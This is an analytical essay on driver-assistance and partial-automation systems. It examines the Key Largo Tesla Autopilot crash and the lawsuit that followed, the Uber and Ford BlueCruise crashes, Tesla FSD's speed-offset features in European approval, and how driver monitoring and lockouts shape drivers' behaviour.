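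McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he said in 2025, according to Fast Company. By then he had good reason to put some of the blame on the car. What he told police at the scene may be better evidence, because he said he had been "using cruise control" when he had in fact been overriding it. But he also accepted that he knew before the crash that the car would not stop at stop signs and that watching the road was his job.

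The override may not explain why the car failed to brake. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified against Tesla, thought the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the car's speed, among other things, had probably kept emergency braking from activating. He never firmly concluded that it should have activated. A driver who left Autopilot set at 45 mph and reached for a phone might therefore also have hit the Tahoe, though less hard.

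### Benavides v. Tesla

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, because it measured drivers' attention by the force on the steering wheel, and because the car detected obstacles without warning the driver or braking. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The owner's manual restricted automated steering to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to use it on Card Sound Road.

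Their best evidence about supervision was McGee's record. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, put the car in park and set off again, and it took him 2.5 minutes on average to get Autopilot back. On the day of the crash he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. He resembles the one driver who accounted for most of the lockouts in Mueller and colleagues' study.

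Moore argued that suspending Autopilot for a week after each lockout would have kept it off that day or made McGee more careful. His evidence that suspensions change behaviour came partly from informal conversations with other Tesla owners, but the judge pointed out that Tesla has since adopted such a policy.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that no car then on sale would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. Only one model in 2019, a Cadillac, restricted its system to suitable roads, and only four watched the driver with a camera. Tesla also said that the car had detected the obstacles in a "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and can't operate the brakes. It argued that making cars brake for objects outside their lane would cause them to brake for things that weren't there.

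By Tesla's count, McGee received one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds, but none concerned the Tahoe. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds at 62 mph. Hard braking from that point could have stopped the car in roughly 50 metres on a dry road. A warning would have left McGee little time to look up and brake, so on these figures the lack of automatic braking mattered more than the lack of an alarm.

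Tesla and the plaintiffs both relied on the fact that McGee had a hand on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. Tesla argued that he was in control and that stricter monitoring of his hands would have changed nothing, while the plaintiffs argued that a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. The two arguments are compatible, and together they favour monitoring a driver's eyes.

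Whether McGee would have crashed without Autopilot is harder to settle. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer can't look at the floor for long without leaving the lane.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. It awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the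 verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

On appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary consumers who were steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take back control. That seems right for a driver who is doing both. But McGee's car was steering itself for nearly all of the last minute before the crash, and what an ordinary driver would expect in that situation is much less obvious.

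The verdict doesn't settle this question. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jurors accepted, so the 33% may reflect the monitoring system, the choice of road or the warnings rather than confusion about the override. It may also have mattered to the jurors that Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion*.

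### Tempe, 2018

A year before the Key Largo crash, a test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental self-driving system and paid the operator to supervise it. The operator had been in charge for about 19 minutes when Herzberg walked her bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk.

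The system classified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. According to Fortune (2018), it determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to step in. The system could not alert the operator, who was probably watching a video on a phone.

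The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death*, 2019). In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the cause, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble.

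Those 72 runs were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. A car with a 4% chance of a serious failure on each run would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 72 runs without one. Green's argument explains why an operator might stop expecting trouble, but it explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a video, because someone who starts a video has decided not to watch the road, although boredom may have prompted the decision.

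### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise, 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two nighttime crashes, eight days apart, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E had its hands-free system, BlueCruise, switched on. Both drivers were ordinary owners or users.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Ford | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
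| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Obstacle | One stationary car | Two stationary cars |
| What the vehicle ahead did | Changed lanes just in time | Swerved round them, then hit a barrier |
| What the Ford's driver was doing | Using the car's touchscreen system | Probably using a phone, while impaired by alcohol |
| Braking or steering before impact | None recorded | None recorded |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

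The sequence resembles one Volvo staged on its test track, where the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle. But Volvo's drivers mostly had their eyes on the road, while investigators concluded that both Ford drivers were distracted.

BlueCruise monitored where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, so the San Antonio driver could look away repeatedly without triggering a warning. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Investigators also found that the situations in both crashes were probably beyond what the Fords' collision warning and emergency braking could handle.

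Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This doesn't contradict the board, which criticized the design. For example, it faulted Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

### False reassurance with the system overridden and with it on

McGee had cancelled part of the car's assistance himself by pressing the accelerator, as he would to speed up in any car. The Ford drivers had their systems on, but the systems could not be relied on to stop for stationary cars at that speed in the dark. All three drivers may have believed that their cars were protecting them, but McGee would have needed different information from the Ford drivers to correct that belief. A clearer display of what was active might have helped McGee, if he had looked at it. A display showing the Ford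 drivers that everything was on would have been accurate, but it might have reassured them further.

Overriding a system is usually less dangerous than this comparison suggests. A driver who presses the accelerator to get through a roundabout, for example, is normally watching the road. McGee's override became dangerous when he also stopped watching the road.

The cases also show a problem with limiting an automated system's speed. Tesla's system capped McGee's speed at 45 mph, but he overrode the cap and lost cruise control's braking. Ford's system let the Philadelphia driver travel 27 mph over the limit in roadworks, which the NTSB named as a contributing factor. If drivers can override a cap by pressing lightly on the accelerator, some may go just as fast with less assistance. Without a cap, the assistance would stay on at a speed where it may be unable to stop the car.

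### Crashes that didn't happen

Crash investigations can establish that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often. Suppose investigators have files on ten crashes in which the car and the driver both missed a hazard. The car might have missed 1,000 hazards in total, of which drivers caught 990, or only 20, of which drivers caught ten. The ten files would look the same in both cases, although drivers supervised very well in the first and badly in the second.

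According to Tesla, McGee had driven to the same junction dozens of times and braked for the stop sign each time. None of those stops led to an investigation. Investigators also don't examine cases where a driver switches a system off in roadworks and so never learns whether it would have stopped for a queue.

The number of crashes involving partial automation is uncertain. No federal rule requires these systems to record crash data, and Ford's remote data collection does not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report, and concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete. A manufacturer that detects more of its own crashes could therefore appear to have a more dangerous system.

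## What makers and regulators changed, and how drivers responded

Carmakers and regulators have tried to get drivers to use these systems, and to use them properly, by letting the systems operate at higher speeds, making safety systems harder to switch off, monitoring drivers more strictly and, with Level 3, no longer requiring them to supervise the driving. Hardly anyone has published data on how drivers responded.

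### Tesla's speed profiles

In the United States, FSD offers five driving modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Just Auto says they range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. Tesla added Mad Max in October 2025. The faster modes give a driver who is late an alternative to taking over. They also address a complaint Tesla owners made to Nordhoff and De Winter, that the car was more cautious than they were.

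Later that month, the road safety regulator NHTSA said it was asking Tesla about Mad Max. It had already opened an investigation into whether FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. According to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, that investigation was still active in April 2026, as was another into whether FSD warned drivers when its cameras could not see properly.

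It is not clear whether the faster modes reduced takeovers. None of the eight studies in Tesla's dashboard of evidence for European regulators compares takeovers at different speed settings. Simply comparing modes would be misleading, because a driver in a hurry is more likely both to choose Mad Max and to press the accelerator. Comparing the same owners before and after the October 2025 update would be fairer, and Tesla presumably has the data.

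### How far over the limit a European Tesla may go

European drivers got two features instead of the five modes. Speed Offset let the driver set the car's maximum speed a chosen percentage above the limit it had recognised, at first up to 50%. Contextual Max Speed changes the maximum according to what the car detects around it, which can include the speed of other vehicles. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says the car adapts to other traffic if the limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate.

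The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 under Article 39, an EU procedure that lets one country provisionally approve technology that does not fit existing rules. Other EU countries may then recognise the approval for their own roads, but EU-wide approval requires a vote by a committee of national representatives.

UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation. It bars systems from letting the driver set a default offset that takes the maximum speed above the limit, as Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports. Tesla asked for five exemptions from the regulation. One would allow the car to exceed the detected limit to suit surrounding traffic, as Contextual Max Speed does, but none mentions a margin chosen by the driver. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) therefore called on the EU to reject Speed Offset.

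ETSC also wanted the EU to reject Contextual Max Speed in its current form, but for a different reason. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) reports that ETSC objects to the feature because it lets a car exceed the speed limit on the grounds that other drivers are doing so. ETSC also fears that approval would give every manufacturer a model for ignoring speed limits. It accepts that a car may use signs and the road layout to work out the limit.

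Governments disagreed about how much it mattered that FSD could exceed speed limits. The Swedish Transport Administration told the EU committee not to approve FSD unless Tesla removed that ability, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. An Estonian official had similar worries, but Estonia recognised the Dutch approval because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority also stressed the driver's responsibility. Holding the driver responsible determines who pays the fine, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian from a car doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

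In October, Germany's transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to limit the margin to 10% and promised to support EU approval. RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and other speed-related functions are off by default, although RDW did not say which ones. Tesla also renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

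| Speed limit | Maximum with a 50% offset | Maximum with a 10% offset | Time a 10% offset can save over 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h | 1 min 49 s |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h | 1 min 5 s |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h | 33 s |
| 130 km/h | 195 km/h | 143 km/h | 25 s |

Because the margin resets to zero, it is arguably no longer a "default" offset. But a driver can still set it to 10% at the start of a journey and exceed every speed limit along the way.

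The smaller margin also does not address cases where FSD speeds without the driver having asked it to. A Belgian organisation reported in September that FSD had repeatedly recognised 30 km/h signs but driven faster than the limit. Auto.cz points out that the testers were using neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed.

The committee is due to meet on 15 December 2026, and its draft agenda lists a possible vote on FSD for the first time. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen countries already allow the system. They include Italy and Finland, which had raised concerns but recognised the Dutch approval a week after the margin was cut. France has said it won't authorise the system as it stands, but it can't block the vote alone. Jakobi (2026) writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that a European Commission letter shows all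 the parties involved still consider technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

### Whether a car that speeds is worth keeping on

The best argument for letting a system exceed the speed limit by some margin is that some drivers will speed whatever the car does. If the system won't go faster, they will press the accelerator or switch the system off and lose some of its protection just as they start speeding. McGee did this in Key Largo when he overrode Autopilot's 45 mph cap. When the Porsche commuters wanted to go faster on a straight road, they usually raised the chosen speed, which kept the function on. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, Americans were much more willing to accept a limiter that allowed them 10 mph over the limit.

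Tesla comes close to making this argument. It complains on its dashboard that some of Regulation 171's restrictions "limit usability and comfort in ways that prevent adoption" of a system that improves safety. That complaint is about restrictions in general and people adopting the system, not about impatient drivers switching it off. On speed in particular, Tesla argues that the car needs to correct wrongly detected limits and avoid driving much more slowly than the vehicles around it. RDW's reason for the margin, as translated by Tesla Mag, is safety and the flow of traffic. Neither Tesla nor RDW offers evidence that drivers would stop cooperating with a car held to the limit.

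Tesla's evidence is an analysis of 708 moments when its engineering cars in Europe were exceeding the detected speed limit on the basis of camera data. In 98% of the 680 moments left after excluding slow traffic, the car was going no faster than the median speed of nearby vehicles travelling in the same direction.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because every sample had at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, and a car can't go faster than the vehicle it is following for long. The selection leaves out empty roads, where no traffic would hold the car back. Tesla concludes that the feature corrects wrongly detected limits, but the published results don't show how many of the 680 limits were wrong, and where a limit was right, the car was speeding along with the traffic around it.

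The argument against a margin is that higher speed may offset the safety benefit of keeping the system on. A widely used rule of thumb from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson is that injury crashes rise with the square of average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. By this rule, a 10% rise in average speed means 21% more injury crashes and 46% more fatal ones. The rule describes average speeds on whole roads, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when one car speeds up.

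Suppose a system cuts both kinds of crash by 20% at any given speed. Without a speed offset, an impatient driver would switch it off and drive 10% over the limit by hand, while a patient driver would leave it on and drive at the limit. With a 10% offset, both would leave it on and drive 10% over. In the table, a risk of 1 is the risk of driving by hand at the limit.

| | Without an offset | With a 10% offset |
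|---|---|---|
| Impatient driver, injury crashes | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| Patient driver, injury crashes | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Impatient driver, fatal crashes | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Patient driver, fatal crashes | 0.80 | 1.17 |

The offset makes impatient drivers safer but patient drivers more dangerous. It reduces injury crashes overall only if more than about 41% of its users are impatient, and deaths only if more than about 56% are. The reset to zero should help, because drivers who are content to keep to the limit now don't have to do anything.

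The result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If the system prevents no crashes, the impatient driver gains nothing from leaving it on, and the patient driver still loses. IIHS found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond what emergency braking and similar features already prevent. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said after its investigation of Ford's system that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says that delaying FSD's approval "will cost lives". Tesla has also claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers, but researchers cited in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* called the figure inflated, saying it assumed replacing every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles,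 with a Tesla.

The cut from 50% to 10% could provide some of the missing evidence. If impatience makes drivers switch FSD off, European owners who had been using large offsets should use FSD less after the update or press the accelerator more often. Owners who never used an offset could serve as a comparison group. RDW may be able to check this, because Tesla sends it data every month instead of once a year, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

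So far, RDW has published much less than that. It carried out more than 1,000 test runs before approving the system, and in June it reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the general American rate of about 0.2 police-reported crashes per 100,000 miles, cars driving that distance would have about 30 crashes, including those caused by other drivers. Either these Teslas crashed far less often than that, or RDW's "relevant incidents" exclude many crashes.

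The same figures work out at about 600 km per car in just over two months, or 9 km a day, which gives a rough idea of how much people used the system. That would be a modest share of most people's driving, even though these owners had a new and much-publicised feature to try. But some cars must have received the software partway through, and RDW did not say whether it counted only the distance driven with FSD on.

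### Making systems harder to switch off

A speed margin makes drivers less tempted to switch a system off, and regulators can also make switching it off more trouble. EU law does this for ISA by requiring it to turn back on at the start of every trip. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a similar standard called "Default-ON". It requires a function to be on at the start of every journey and does not allow the driver to switch it off with a single momentary push of a button.

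Making intelligent speed assistance (ISA) turn back on at every start should work mainly on drivers who don't care much either way. If switching it off takes five seconds, doing so on two trips a day would take about an hour a year, and a driver who hates the beeping will probably accept that. If frequent speeders hate it most, the rule will raise average use by more than it reduces speeding.

The EU requires carmakers to report how much people drive with ISA on and off, and national authorities combine the figures for the European Commission. But the data must be generic and not linked to any individual vehicle or driver. If the figures showed ISA off for 30% of the distance, nobody could tell whether three drivers in ten never used it or every driver switched it off some of the time. The first would be much worse for safety if those drivers were the fastest. The totals could still show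 which kinds of warning drivers tolerate best, which was the Commission's main purpose in collecting them.

American regulators have gone further with automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's 2024 rule, which applies to cars built from September 2029, doesn't let makers fit a switch just for turning it off, except in police vehicles. IIHS found front crash prevention already on in 96% of the cars it inspected, so removing the switch could raise use by only about four percentage points. The rule might do more good in particular situations, such as when drivers use Ford's BlueCruise with emergency braking off. The NTSB criticised Ford for allowing this, and those drivers may be relying on the car more than most.

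Some American states now plan to put speed limiters in the cars of drivers with bad records. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order one for people convicted of driving at more than 100 mph, as an alternative to suspending their licence. Washington State will start a similar scheme in 2029. These schemes address selective recruitment most directly, because they cover drivers who would not choose a limiter and can't lawfully remove it.

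It is too early to know how well court-ordered speed limiters work. New York's city vehicles with bad records sped less after the city fitted limiters, but their drivers were employees whose managers could track them. A private driver under a court order could borrow another car. The British trial also suggests that the effect will end with the order, because speeding returned to about its original level as soon as the researchers switched the limiters off. Virginia's courts could measure how well the orders work by comparing people who had a limiter with people who lost their licence, but they would have to allow for the possibility that judges offer limiters to drivers who already seem less likely to speed again.

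### Making systems less irritating

Drivers have no reason to switch off a system they don't mind. IIHS found many more lane systems switched on in 2024 than around 2016, after manufacturers had replaced many of the beeps with vibrations. From 2026, Euro NCAP's scores partly depend on how smoothly and accurately assistance systems behave in ordinary driving, so a car can lose points if its systems annoy the driver. ANCAP, its counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, has made a similar change.

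Nobody seems to have tested whether owners of the higher-scoring cars, with their gentler design, leave their systems on more. Inspectors at dealerships could check this for lane systems that keep their last setting. They couldn't check it for systems that meet Euro NCAP's Default-ON standard, because those would be on whenever the inspector started the car.

Annoyance can also affect how well people supervise partial automation. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel slightly, for example to give a lorry more room. In a 2020 assessment reproduced by autoevolution (2020), Euro NCAP criticised Tesla's Autopilot for resisting the driver's steering and then disengaging. Other systems keep steering after the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, which IIHS calls cooperative steering.

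IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems. When the driver steers within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on, while GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison was not simply between hands-free and hands-on driving.

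The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of the same make as their own, with partial automation visibly on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. The researchers asked the owners whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

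| Situation | Would steer to one side: owners of cooperative systems compared with others | Would keep hands off the wheel: owners of cooperative systems compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Pickup and trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Pickup and trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system. This fits the Leeds simulator study, in which drivers using a hands-off system reacted later to pedestrians and would have had to cancel the system to slow down. If she is right, cooperative steering is one of the few remedies that improve supervision without making drivers less willing to use the system.

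But the survey can't establish this. The owners watched a video and reported what they thought they would do. They had also chosen their own cars, so Ford and Nissan drivers may have been more cautious than GM and Tesla drivers before they used partial automation. With only two brands in each group, another difference between the brands could also have produced these results. An experiment could settle this by using one car and changing only what happens when the driver steers.

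The owners were also often wrong about their own cars. Researchers showed them a gentle steering adjustment and asked how their system would respond. Most thought it would stay on and keep helping, including many whose system would not. Together with Mueller's explanation, this suggests that drivers can pick up a habit from a system without understanding it. This misunderstanding can be dangerous because if a Tesla owner nudges the car away from a lorry and then lets go of the wheel, believing Autopilot is still steering, nothing may be steering the car. Super Cruise can resume on its own, but only after the driver has returned the car to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay.

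### Reminders and lockouts

Manufacturers and regulators also try to make drivers watch the road. In Europe, FSD uses a cabin camera to check where the driver is looking, and it assesses whether the driver's hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who looks away during a manoeuvre gets a "strike", and RDW says that persistent inattention leads to a temporary lockout. San Vicente (2026) reported in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* that in November RDW also approved a requirement for drivers to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Jakobi adds that attention warnings now come earlier.

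Under the 130 km/h rule, a driver on an Italian motorway with a 130 km/h limit can still set the car to 143 km/h but must then hold the wheel. Some drivers will give up the 25 seconds saved every 10 km to keep their hands free. The rule seems a better way to discourage speeding than cutting off the assistance, because drivers who speed anyway keep the system's help and have at least one hand on the wheel. Tesla could easily measure the effect by checking how many owners now choose a speed just below the threshold.

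RDW seems to have become more cautious about what monitoring achieves. In April it said strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". Its June explanation compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas without it, not with other manufacturers' systems.

Tesla's evidence that drivers stay attentive comes mostly from its own monitoring. The system had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America. Before 0.6% of them, or about three million, it had prompted the driver to look at the road. These figures include only the inattention that the system detected, so a driver who was looking at the road but thinking about something else would count as attentive.

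Regulation 171 would prevent the car from starting some manoeuvres while the driver was inattentive, and Tesla has asked for an exemption. Tesla argues that FSD has far fewer collisions during lane changes than people driving Teslas by hand. It also reports that over 90% of the drivers in its European engineering cars checked a mirror, a window or the screen before the car crossed the lane line. Engineers are paid to check, so ordinary owners probably check less often.

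Another of Tesla's figures may partly reflect people switching the system off. Drivers on highways had 67% fewer "fatigue events" with FSD on than when driving by hand, which Tesla treats as a sign that monitoring works. But some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees switched FSD off when they were tired because supervising it was too much effort. If many owners do the same, their tiredness will count towards the manual driving figures, and FSD will appear to prevent fatigue even if it has no effect on it.

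Strict monitoring can also lead drivers to switch the system off temporarily. In 2025, Musk said that owners were turning FSD off to read text messages without triggering warnings, then turning it back on. Musk has an interest in looser monitoring, but the behaviour is plausible, and it would leave drivers with no help steering while they read their phones.

Lockouts can also be too weak. Autopilot repeatedly locked McGee out, but he could usually get it back within minutes. A determined driver can learn to get round a short lockout, as Mueller and colleagues' drivers learned the timing of reminders. The week-long suspension Tesla later adopted is harder to evade, but it also gives an inattentive driver time to do a lot of manual driving. Whether that is safer depends on whether steering makes the driver look up. To find out, Tesla would need to compare crashes per car, including the days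 when the system was suspended, among drivers just above and just below the number of strikes that triggers a suspension. Looking only at miles driven with FSD on would make any suspension seem to work, because suspensions remove the worst supervisors from the count.

ETSC shares Endsley's concern that people supervise capable systems poorly, and argues that monitoring can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It wants a public debate on whether to allow hands-free driving off motorways. The United Kingdom and Japan have asked UN regulators to pause work on new rules for these systems until there is more experience with the current ones.

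### Selling cars that need no supervision

If people are bad at supervising, manufacturers can build cars that don't need supervision. Honda leased 100 cars with a Level 3 system for traffic jams in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes began selling one in Germany the following year. International rules at first limited such systems to 60 km/h. Since 2023 they have allowed up to 130 km/h, but no manufacturer came close to that limit. BMW's system stayed at 60 km/h, and Mercedes's eventually reached 95 km/h in Germany.

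BMW has since withdrawn its system for lack of demand, and Mercedes has paused its own. The price helps to explain why. BMW charged €5,110. A commuter who spent 20 minutes of each working day in motorway traffic slow enough for the system to work, 220 days a year, could use it for about 370 hours over five years, paying about €14 for each hour of not having to watch the road. With only five suitable minutes a day, the price would be €56 an hour. Rain, roadworks or a cold winter would raise the hourly price further.

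Meanwhile, supervised systems improved. BMW and Ford both have hands-free systems approved for European motorways. BMW's supervised system is much cheaper than the Level 3 system it replaced and also works in moving traffic, where most people do most of their driving. The driver has to keep watching the road, but buyers seem to have preferred a system they could use on most trips to one that let them look away on a few. Some may also have looked away while using the supervised system, which would make Level 3 seem poor value for the extra money.

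The poor sales are little evidence of whether owners of Level 3 cars left the system on. The manufacturers have published no usage figures, and people who paid €5,110 for a feature would be an unusual group to study. The Dutch assessors who tried an imitation Level 3 system in traffic jams sometimes took control because it was too slow or left too large a gap, although a low speed cap should cause little impatience in a queue, where the driver has nothing to gain by taking over.

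Impatience will probably matter more if Level 3 systems start to work at motorway speeds. When a supervised Tesla exceeds the limit, the driver is responsible. A manufacturer that is liable for how its car drives has much less reason to offer a mode like Mad Max, so a Level 3 car would probably keep to the limit while other traffic passed it. In return, its driver could read or watch a film. Evidence from cars limited to traffic jams can't settle whether that would be enough to stop people from taking over.
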